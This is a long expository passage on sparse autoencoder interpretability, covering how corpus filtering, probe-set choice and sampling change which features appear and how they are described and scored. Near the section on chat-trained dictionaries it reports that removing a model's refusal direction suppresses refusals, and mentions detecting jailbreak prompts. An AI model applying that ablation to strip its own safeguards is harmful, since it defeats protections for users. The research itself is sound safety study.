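Many text corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and their makers remove most of it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that the filters of two widely used corpora, FineWeb and C4, keep 33.2% and 46.8% of the raw pages that pass language identification. C4's makers also deleted individual lines, so the pages they kept may be incomplete.

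*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents each step and how much text it removes. The first step extracts the main text from each page and discards the HTML tags and much of the menu text. A feature for HTML can then fire only where a page displays markup as text, as a programming tutorial might.

Next they keep only pages that a language classifier gives an English score of at least 0.65. The threshold comes from an earlier corpus, and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) notes that pages below it usually contain no natural text. A page containing only base64 or DNA sequences would probably fail, but an English article with a short encoded string could pass. C4's makers required a 0.99 probability of English, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

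FineWeb also adopts C4's rule of dropping any document that contains a curly bracket. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that C4's creators chose this rule because they wanted only natural language, and many programming languages use curly brackets. In a test by Penedo and colleagues, the rule removed only 2.8% of tokens, but these included nearly all code in languages such as C and Java. Sun and colleagues measured firing rates on C4, so a feature that fires only on curly brackets would have looked dead to them.

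Three further rules drop documents in which at most 12% of lines end in punctuation, at least 10% of characters are in repeated lines, or at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22% of tokens. Tables, logs and program listings are likely to meet at least one of these conditions. Penedo and colleagues warn that code is probably "not prevalent" in FineWeb and suggest adding other datasets. They also replace email addresses and public IP addresses, so few real examples remain for a feature that responds to either.

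Deduplication, by contrast, keeps one copy. FineWeb targeted documents that were at least 75% similar within each snapshot of the web, which reduced 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. If 1,000 nearly identical pages in one snapshot share an unusual template, roughly one will remain. A feature for that template can still fire, but much less often.

The effect of any filter on a feature's rate by document depends on two survival shares:

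new rate = old rate × (share of suitable documents that survive ÷ share of all documents that survive)

Suppose 0.5% of documents contain base64, and a filter keeps 2% of those but 33.2% of all documents. The share of documents containing base64 falls to 0.03%, and the number of random documents needed for a 95% chance that a base64 feature fires at least once rises from about 600 to about 10,000.

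A filter can also make a type of content more common. Penedo and colleagues made FineWeb-Edu by keeping only the FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as educational. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted source code slightly better, and Reddit posts worse, than one trained on FineWeb, which suggests that the filter had made code more common.

Filters that compare text with a model of good writing can be especially likely to remove text in unusual formats. CC-100, another web corpus, excludes text that a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicted too well or too poorly. Gao and colleagues trained identical models on equal amounts of CC-100 and raw Common Crawl. On source code, the CC-100 model scored 1.65 bits per byte and the raw-text model scored 0.93, where lower is better. They suspect that the Wikipedia filter caused the difference, but they did not test it separately.

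### Missing markers and missing sources

Chat models process text in a format that ordinary documents lack. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a chat template wraps each message in special tokens that separate it from the others. Web pages rarely contain these tokens, and saved conversations lack them if the researcher kept only the words.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base model with its chat version using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models. Of the features found only in the chat model, 40% fired mainly on template tokens, which mark the structure of a chat, such as the start of each turn. These tokens also matter to the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's on template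 tokens alone. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the features did.

Sometimes a random sample misses content because the corpus leaves out a whole source. *Pile Uncopyrighted* is a copy of the Pile without five parts that make up 25% of the original text: two collections of books, film and television subtitles, YouTube subtitles, and web pages linked from Reddit. Tian and colleagues drew their 2 million tokens from this copy when they studied the larger Gemma dictionaries. If a feature fires only on the format of film subtitles, and no other source contains that format, the feature never fires on the copy. An autoencoder trained on such a corpus might never learn the feature.

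If a feature never activates in a large sample from the copy, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its rate in the copy but not in the full Pile. Sampling more text from the copy does not provide that missing bound.

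## How much do the corpus and the random draw change what a feature seems to mean?

The choice of corpus can change what a feature appears to respond to, even if the feature fires in every corpus a researcher tries. Drawing new examples from the same corpus usually changes the feature's description less, but it can greatly change the scores researchers use to judge that description.

### One neuron, three meanings

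In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the corpus affects what a neuron seems to mean in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through it: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the values of the last layer's 768 neurons at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence. They then picked neurons at random and looked for a pattern in the ten sentences that gave each neuron its highest values.

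On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to represent song titles. The sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences opened with a date and described a historical event. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each corpus alone would have suggested a clear and plausible meaning for the neuron. Across the four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

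The annotators knew which corpus each set of sentences came from, but not whether it contained the top-activating sentences or a random sample. Some sets contained the sentences that activated most strongly along a random direction, which is a sum of all 768 neurons with random weights.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
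| Highest values of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators can't have imagined most of the patterns, since they agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random samples. But the top sentences for random directions showed patterns as often as those for neurons, so a clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is poor evidence that the neuron represents anything in particular.

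Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way sentences are arranged in BERT's activations. A simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, so each corpus fills its own region. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. Suppose each sentence had only two activations, with the Quora questions around (1, 8) and the Wikipedia sentences around (1, −8). The song questions are at the edge of the Quora region, at (4, 8), and the dated events are at the edge of the Wikipedia region, at (4, −8). The first neuron has the value 4 on both groups, its highest in each corpus, although the groups are far apart and share nothing else.

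Some patterns held in every corpus. For 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four corpora, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

A BERT neuron has a value on every sentence, so any corpus will yield ten top-activating sentences for it. A sparse autoencoder feature is often inactive on a corpus that lacks the content it responds to. This only partly protects against the illusion, because many features, including the Arabic feature, also activate weakly on unrelated text. In a corpus without Arabic, these weak activations would be the Arabic feature's strongest, and a description based on them would be wrong.

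The effect also occurs in image models. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons of a scene-recognition network twice, each time using a different collection of photographs with labelled objects. Sixty of the neurons received very different labels from the two collections. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with one and "horse" with the other. The collections differ considerably in content, with dogs in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images that resemble the network's training data.

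### Strong examples and typical ones

Within one corpus, the description still depends on which firings the researcher selects. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a language model shown a feature's strongest firings described the feature as responding to buffers, things that separate or protect. A random selection of firings also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, so the feature seems to respond partly to spelling. Another language model used each description to predict which texts activate the feature. It was right 93% of the time with the description based on the random selection and 74% with the one based on the strongest firings.

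For a second feature, the strongest examples worked better than the random selection. They led to a description about food, often leftovers, which gave 89% accuracy. The random selection led to a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which gave 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

### Scoring descriptions automatically

Nobody can check thousands of descriptions by hand, so researchers usually have a language model score them. Four scores are common:

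- **Simulation:** the model predicts from the description how strongly the feature will activate. The score is the correlation between predicted and real values, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.
- **Detection:** the model sorts texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- **Fuzzing:** the model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the description. The scale is the same as for detection.
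- **Purity:** the model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept. The score approaches 1 if the feature's strongest activations all fall on texts that clearly express it.

Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing, and *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced this version of purity. The scores can disagree about the same description. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, one feature's description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because it identified the right words but not the contexts in which the feature fires on them. Puri and colleagues found that the 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had lower average purity than the whole group.

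### Two models, four corpora, five draws

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such scores depend on the probe set in two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. The probe sets came from the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and source code from GitHub, with 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each, or 320,000 tokens per corpus. If tokens were independent draws, a feature's failure to fire on a sample of this size would show only that it fires on fewer than about 1 in 107,000 tokens.

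The researchers wanted about 250 active features per experiment. For Pythia-160M they sampled 300 candidates, but for Apertus-8B they needed 2,000 because its features fired less often. About one in eight Apertus candidates passed their activation threshold. By design, the average Apertus feature fires on 0.24% of tokens, or nearly 800 times in 320,000. Most firings must therefore come from a minority of features, unless many of the others fired only below the threshold.

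To test the effect of the corpus, they had the same features described and scored on all four corpora. To test the effect of the draw, they made five random selections of ten texts from the 100 Pile texts that activated each feature most strongly. Google's Gemini Flash wrote and scored the descriptions. They used the same autoencoders throughout, so the results don't show how features differ between training runs.

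Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features reflects how consistently some features score higher than others. The variance within features measures how much one feature's score changes when the corpus or draw does. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. By a common convention, 0.75 is good and values below 0.5 are poor. An estimate can fall below zero if scores from the same feature agree no better than scores from different features.

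| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia-160M | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus-8B | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

All sixteen values are poor. Rewording a description had much less effect on simulation scores (ICCs of 0.86 and 0.93) and detection scores (0.82 and 0.93). Fuzzing scores were unstable even under rewording, with ICCs of 0.24 and 0.27.

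Averages over many features can hide this instability. Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74 with one corpus and 0.76 with another, although far more features never activated on the first. The medians could be similar even if different features scored well on each corpus, and they don't measure the features that never activated.

### A shift that all features share

The values for the draw are low at least partly because the scores of all features seem to have shifted together from one draw to the next. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. On Apertus-8B they were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. If each feature's texts had been randomly selected separately, an average over about 240 features should vary by only about 0.02. The shifts were much larger and ranked the draws in the same order on both models,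 which suggests that something affected all features in a draw alike. One possibility is a random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's list of strongest texts. The version of the ICC that van der Ben and colleagues use for draws counts such shared shifts as disagreement.

Rankings are a cleaner test because they don't change when every score rises or falls by the same amount. Two random lists of ten from 239 features would share 0.4 features on average. The paper divides the actual overlap between top-ten lists by this chance level, so a ratio of 1 means no better than chance. For simulation scores across draws, the ratio was 0.8 on Pythia-160M and 1.0 on Apertus-8B, so a feature's place in the top ten on one draw was practically useless for predicting its place on the next. Purity did slightly better, at 1.7 and 2.2, and fuzzing reached 6.2 and 4.5. Across rewordings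 of the same description, the ratios for simulation were 28 and 44.

For detection, the overlap across draws was 2.1 and 1.0, but detection scores rank features only coarsely. Each score is based on yes-or-no answers for ten activating and ten other texts, so scores change in steps of 0.05. Many features therefore tie, and the top ten is partly arbitrary.

The paper also compares these effects with differences between three designs of sparse autoencoder. On Pythia-160M, the three designs' average simulation scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.76, a much narrower range than between draws. Van der Ben and colleagues divided the variation in scores among five sources: corpus, draw, describing model, wording and design. Corpus and draw together accounted for 59% to 88% of the variation in seven of eight cases, and for 37% in the eighth, fuzzing on Apertus-8B. Design accounted for at most 3%, except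 for detection on Apertus-8B, where it reached 15%. These shares come from the paper's detailed table, but its main text gives somewhat different figures.

These estimates are rough, because the experiments did not cover every combination of choices and the three designs share no features that could be compared individually. They are still a good reason to distrust comparisons between papers that used different texts. Comparing two designs on the same random draw is safer, because a shift that affects all features would largely cancel out.

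### Specialisation or noise?

A feature's score can differ between corpora without being wrong. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that a specialised feature may respond to one thing in prose and have little to respond to in code. The descriptions of one Pythia feature mentioned bacteria, infections and diseases on the three mostly prose corpora, and computer viruses on code. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. The feature probably responds to viruses and infection more broadly, and each corpus revealed part of that range.

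Other cases are harder to explain this way. Feature 4081 of Apertus-8B was described as titles and headings on the Pile, the end of a phrase on C4, passive constructions on Wikipedia, and comments in assembly language, a low-level programming language, on GitHub. Three of the paper's four example features for the corpus test received descriptions about assembly language on the code corpus, although they come from two models and have little in common on the other corpora. Those descriptions probably reflect the corpus more than the features. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw something similar on Quora, where the most unusual 1% of questions filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. Removing those questions did not eliminate the illusion.

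Van der Ben and colleagues consider the comparison between the Pile and C4 the strongest evidence of noise. They describe both as general web text, so specialisation should matter little, yet the ICC was still poor and the top tens by simulation score overlapped less than expected by chance. The argument is reasonable, but the corpora differ more than that description suggests. The Pile, for example, includes source code, which C4's filters mostly remove. The test with five draws avoids this problem because every text comes from the same corpus.

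But that test mostly found unstable scores rather than unstable meanings. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations, while the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. On the paper's similarity scale, where 1 means identical, descriptions for the two models averaged 0.94 and 0.95 across rewordings, 0.89 and 0.88 across draws, and 0.84 and 0.82 across corpora. The paper calls all of these high, but the four descriptions of feature 4081, which share no obvious concept, still scored 0.81. By that standard, descriptions from different corpora were often not very similar.

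The corpus test also leaves out the features that depend most on the corpus. It compares only features that fired on all four corpora, which were 190 of the 258 active Pythia features and 189 of the 264 active Apertus features.

### Features known from a handful of examples

Rare features provide fewer examples for each of these checks. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active on the Pile, 115 activated on fewer than ten of the 10,000 sequences. Their descriptions are based on those few sequences, perhaps sometimes only one.

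Having few examples is not necessarily a problem. When Puri and colleagues gave a language model 5, 15 or 50 activating texts per autoencoder feature, average purity rose only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.69 to 0.71. But this may not hold when the five examples are the only ones available, rather than strong ones selected from a large corpus.

Suppose 30% of a feature's firings are on a second kind of content. Five independent examples would contain none of it 17% of the time, ten examples 3%, and fifteen 0.5%. If the five examples all come from one document, they may provide little more information than a single example, and the chance of missing the second kind of content is closer to 70%. A description based on them can still look convincing, because passages from one document tend to share a topic, style and layout.

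Resampling can measure part of this uncertainty. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) work with image networks, but their method applies to any probe set. They draw a new set of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and label the neuron again. After 100 rounds, they keep the most frequent labels that together account for at least 95 of the rounds. This list of candidate meanings reflects the uncertainty better than a single label when several fit almost equally well.

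For a rare feature, the list can be misleadingly short. If a feature fired on only three texts, about 5% of the resampled sets will contain none of them, and in the rest the feature will fire only on copies of those three. The label will look stable even if all three texts come from one odd document. Resampling whole documents would reveal that the texts share a single document, but it cannot add content that the probe set lacks.

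The measure of fit also affects what a neuron seems to mean. Yan and colleagues simulated a concept present in one input per thousand and a neuron active on 5% of inputs. The neuron was active on 90% of the inputs with the concept, yet more than 98% of its activity fell on other inputs. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which concept and neuron agree, stabilized faster than any other measure they tried. But this label's accuracy is 95.08%, barely above the 95.00% that a label for something that never occurs would get. Measures that compare inputs with and without the concept avoid this problem but need more data. By the paper's formula for one of them, reaching the same margin of error takes about 250 times as many random inputs for a concept in 0.1% of inputs as for one in half of them.

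Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus, how they selected the examples, the number of draws, the model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability. For rare features, it would also help to report how many separate documents the examples came from. If a feature has fired five times, always on base64 in email attachments, it could represent either base64 or attachments. Testing it on a base64 image in a web page's source code might show which, whereas more emails of the same kind would not.

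## Can a feature be missing before probing starts?

A probe set can only activate features in the autoencoder's dictionary, and researchers train that dictionary on a sample of text. If the sample held almost no base64, the dictionary may have no feature for it, even if the network processes base64 well. Adding base64 strings to the probe set would then activate other features, such as ones for random letters or digits, but not a base64 feature.

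A researcher who finds no base64 feature cannot tell at first whether the dictionary lacks one or the probe set failed to trigger it. One encoded email attachment may be enough to find the feature if it exists, but if the dictionary lacks it, the researcher needs a different dictionary. The researcher can check by running text known to contain base64 and seeing whether any feature activates specifically on it.

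### The London boroughs

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues checked whether Claude 3 Sonnet had features for many concepts. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features with the highest values on the last token. Claude then described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A feature for "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just count as a Feynman feature, but one for mid-20th century physicists in general would not.

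Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them, but researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. The true share could be somewhat higher, because their method misses a feature that ranks below the top five, fires on a different token or gets a poor description. Still, the model's answers show that it has information about every borough, so a lack of information doesn't explain why they found no features for the other 40%.

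The rebuilt activations may contain information about a concept even without a dedicated feature for it. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York state could together specify New York City. Probing such a dictionary with text about New York City would activate both features but reveal no feature for the city itself.

### How common must a concept be?

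The researchers also tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose names with few other meanings and counted how often each one appeared with a space on each side in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. The count is rough because it includes the verb "lead" among mentions of the metal and leaves out any name followed by a comma.

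Elements mentioned often in the text almost always had a feature, while those mentioned rarely or not at all did not. The other categories showed the same pattern, with a similar threshold. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a feature at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live features (those that fired at least once in the test on 10 million tokens). When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by N, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided.

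This threshold can be compared with the test for dead features. The last three columns of the table are calculated on the assumption that mentions are independent and that a feature fires once per mention. They are not results from the paper.

| Dictionary | Live features | One over live features | Expected firings in 10 million tokens | Chance of no firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.03 million | 97 in 100 million | 9.7 | 0.006% |
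| 4 million | 2.7 million | 37 in 100 million | 3.7 | 2.5% |
| 34 million | 12 million | 8 in 100 million | 0.8 | 43% |

In the largest dictionary, the test would miss a feature for a concept at the threshold more than 40% of the time, and the researchers would count that feature as dead. Some of the 22 million features they counted as dead may therefore just be rare. A miss is more likely if mentions of the concept come in clumps, and less likely if the feature also fires on related text, as the Rwanda feature does when a passage describes the country without naming it. The number of live features comes from the same test, so if the test missed many rare ones, the real threshold is lower than the one in the table.

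Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features, about 80 times as many as their largest dictionary has. They add that if the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training text must grow in the same proportion. Training compute scales with the number of features times the number of training steps, so it would then rise by a factor of roughly 7,000. The extrapolation is based on only three dictionaries and on concepts with one-word names, and a billion features is far outside the range they tested.

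### Why common concepts come first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive a similar order from the loss that training minimises. In their simplest case, a concept is one direction that is either present or absent. Without a feature for the concept, the autoencoder incurs a loss of 1 each time it appears. With one, it incurs only a sparsity penalty, λ, which is smaller than 1. For a concept present on a share p of tokens, a feature therefore lowers the average loss by

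p × (1 − λ)

With a λ of 0.1, a feature for a concept that appears on one token in a thousand lowers the loss by 0.0009. For a concept that appears on one token in 100 million, the reduction is 100,000 times smaller. A dictionary of N features reaches the lowest loss by covering the N most common concepts, so the rarest concepts have no feature.

Larger dictionaries don't use all their extra features for new concepts, however. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has a San Francisco feature that corresponds to two features in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest. Michaud and colleagues describe how such splitting could go much further. If a concept takes a continuous range of values, like points on a circle, an autoencoder can keep lowering its loss slightly by using more features that each cover a shorter arc. If the concept is common enough, these small gains can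 exceed the gain from covering a rare concept. In one simulation, one such concept took up most of a 100-million-feature dictionary, which covered only 3 million concepts in all.

It is not yet known whether this happens in real networks. When the researchers trained autoencoders on shapes that varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the benefit of extra features levelled off early. If concepts in real networks have similar shapes, splitting may not cause autoencoders to miss many rare features.

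### Dictionaries trained on chat

The completeness study could not show whether a concept has to be common in the network's training text or in the dictionary's, because the two texts were so similar. Experiments can separate these two possibilities by keeping the network fixed and changing only the dictionary's training text.

In 2024, researchers tried this with Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, and its refusal direction. They found this direction by averaging the activations on harmful instructions and subtracting the average on harmless ones. Removing it from the activations makes a model much less likely to refuse. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on 400 million tokens each, one on the Pile without its copyrighted parts and the other on a collection of chatbot conversations. They put both datasets into the model's chat format, so the format alone couldn't explain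 a difference between the dictionaries.

The chat dictionary had a feature that fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. It alone approximated the refusal direction better than 32 features from the Pile dictionary combined. The Pile feature most important for rebuilding the refusal direction fired on the chat format's special tokens, often at the end of an answer, and had no obvious connection to refusal. Removing the best chat feature's direction also suppressed refusals more effectively than removing the best Pile feature's.

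The researchers then trained dictionaries on the base model, the version without chat training. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations from chat text captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from the Pile. In this comparison, the text used to train the dictionary mattered more than the model version. The experiment covered one small model, with a single dictionary for each combination of model version and text.

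*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports a similar benefit in medicine, where dictionaries trained only on medical text rebuilt activations better than broad ones and had features that corresponded more closely to clinical concepts.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that training dictionaries on chat data only partly solves the problem. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. A linear classifier trained directly on the activations was almost perfect, even on jailbreaks it had not seen in training. No single dictionary feature could separate the training examples. A classifier that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on new jailbreaks. Retraining the dictionaries on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones (training them further)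 helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed only about half the gap with the classifier trained on activations.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, and it too did significantly worse on new jailbreaks. This suggests that the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information, which no choice of features could have recovered. They also consider that single features may be weak because the model does not represent harmful intent as one concept. The linear classifier could be combining many concepts, in which case a dictionary would be correct to have no feature for harmful intent.

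### Specialised dictionaries

Most subjects lack a large, ready-made collection of text like the chatbot conversations. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers and used a retrieval program, which compares texts by meaning, to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a large web corpus. They then fine-tuned a general dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2B on this text and, for comparison, fine-tuned the same dictionary on the whole corpus.

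The specialised dictionary covered many more of the rare tokens in physics papers. A token counted as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some feature promotes most strongly in the model's output. The tokens a feature promotes often differ in meaning from the text that activates it, so this coverage does not directly indicate what a probe set would find.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which rare content contributes little. They replaced the average over N examples with

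(1/t) × log( (e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N )

where L₁ to L_N are the losses on the individual examples and t, the tilt, controls how much the largest losses count. Suppose 99 ordinary examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 5. The average is 1.04, so training has little reason to improve the rare example. With a tilt of 2 the formula gives 2.71, and with a tilt of 10 it gives 4.54, close to the largest loss. Fixing the rare example is now the best way to reduce the total.

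With a higher tilt, the features covered a larger proportion of rare tokens, and automated descriptions predicted more accurately when they fired. Specialised dictionaries trained with the ordinary loss had descriptions no better than those of the comparison dictionary. However, the tilt favours features that fire more broadly and give less precise control over single concepts. Training can also become slower and numerically unstable, and a poor seed leads to poor text. Training repeatedly on the seed itself made the dictionary worse on physics text in a different format.

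In a practical test, Muhamed and colleagues used specialised dictionaries, trained with the ordinary loss, to repair a classifier that told professors from nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it had learned to rely on gender. Removing gender-related features from the general dictionaries raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 24.4% to 76.0%, and with the specialised dictionaries it reached 88.5%. Retraining the classifier nearly eliminated this difference, with accuracy at 89.0% for the general dictionaries and 89.5% for the specialised ones.

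### Does fine-tuning add new features?

A dictionary can get better at rebuilding activations from physics text without gaining any physics features. In another 2024 experiment, a researcher fine-tuned a general dictionary for Gemma 2B on school physics textbooks. It rebuilt the textbook activations well, but its features and the texts that activated them most were nearly the same as before. Describing the features from those texts would therefore have produced the old descriptions.

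Training a second, small dictionary on the general dictionary's errors worked better for finding new features. If the activations for a token are (4, 2) and the general dictionary rebuilds them as (4, 0.5), the second dictionary has to learn the remaining (0, 1.5). Because the general dictionary already accounts for common properties, such as whether a word is a verb, the second has more room for what is missing. In the 2024 experiment, features found this way were rarer on general web text and less similar to existing ones. One feature from a dictionary for college mathematics responded to associativity, the rule that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). It never fired on the general web text, so a researcher who probed the second dictionary with that text alone would have concluded that it was dead.

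Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tested the idea on a larger scale. For each of three kinds of text, they trained 1,024 additional features on a billion tokens. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that a dictionary reproduces, from 0.46 to 0.73 on Russian text, from 0.57 to 0.72 on chemistry and from 0.69 to 0.77 on United Nations debates. On general text it changed by less than 1%. Fine-tuning the whole dictionary instead raised it to 0.85 on the debates but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.52 on general text.

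Much of the gain may come from having more features. When Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 randomly initialised features to the original dictionary and trained only those, explained variance on the debates was 0.77, the same as with training on errors. But with training on errors, fewer features fired per token (61 instead of 64), and the new features overlapped less with the old ones.

### How much training text is enough?

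More recent work suggests that rebuilding activations takes far less text than learning a stable set of features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of FineWeb with dictionaries trained on 500 million. Even those trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million.

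The features themselves differed much more. The researchers paired each feature with its closest counterpart in the 500-million-token dictionary, once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as matched if both methods chose the same counterpart and both similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B with two designs, the standard one described earlier and BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest values across a batch of tokens.

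| Training tokens | Matched features, standard | Matched features, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Two training runs on the same text also learn partly different features, so we shouldn't expect the comparison to reach 100%. But a shortage of examples must play some role for rare concepts. A concept found on one token in ten million appears on average 50 times in 500 million tokens. A random sample of 5 million tokens has a 61% chance of not containing it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a similar shortage in a collection of bird photographs, which had so few examples of purple underparts that the autoencoder learned no dedicated feature for them.

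Choosing a small sample carefully may not make up for its size. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that repeatedly picks the activations farthest from those already chosen. The second method gave better automated description scores in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction. It favoured unusually large activations, which need not belong to rare concepts, and a higher description score does not show that a dictionary covers more rare concepts.

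### Tests with known answers

We can't measure what share of a language model's representations a dictionary captures, because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating artificial activations from directions they have chosen. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. In their more realistic test, the rarest direction was active in about one sample in 300,000 and the most common in about one in 16. They trained four designs of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features, enough to give each direction its own feature.

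All four explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

A simple calculation from the rates the researchers chose shows that the most common 9% of the directions account for about 59% of all activity, and the rarest half for less than 1%. A dictionary that leaves out the rarest half therefore loses hardly any explained variance, so it can do well on that measure and badly on the other.

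Even when every direction was equally common, three of the four designs recovered almost none of them, while TopK recovered 99.9%. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports no complete recovery in 200 training runs on artificial data, although reconstruction was almost perfect. The learned directions were mostly far from the true ones, and about ten times too many features were active at once.

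Good descriptions don't rule out such failures either. On a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. Descriptions of these dictionaries' features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger benchmark with 16,384 known directions. Some directions tend to occur together, and some occur only when a more general one is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The dictionaries have only 4,096 features, because real models probably also represent more things than their dictionaries have features. The researchers scored each feature as a detector for its best-matching direction using F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the direction's appearances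 on which the feature fires) and equals 1 when both are perfect. The best design reached about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common directions, so the information a better dictionary would need was present.

The benchmark can't show much about very rare concepts, because by design its rarest ones appear in about one sample in 2,000. But in some of the dictionaries, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found features that counted as dead but still fired occasionally. The artificial data contained nothing rare enough to explain this, and they suspect that training had got stuck in a poor solution. A feature that almost never fires in a real dictionary could likewise be badly trained, rather than a good detector for something rare.

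## How does stratified sampling find rare features, and what does it cost?

A dictionary feature for rare content stays inactive until a researcher runs that content through the network. Stratified sampling makes this far more likely when the content is concentrated in a part of the corpus that the researcher can identify beforehand. The researcher divides the corpus into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number of documents from each, so a small group can contribute many more documents than it would to a random sample. The sample then contains fewer documents from the other groups, and the researcher has to correct for the uneven sampling before estimating how often a feature fires in the whole corpus.

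### The procedure

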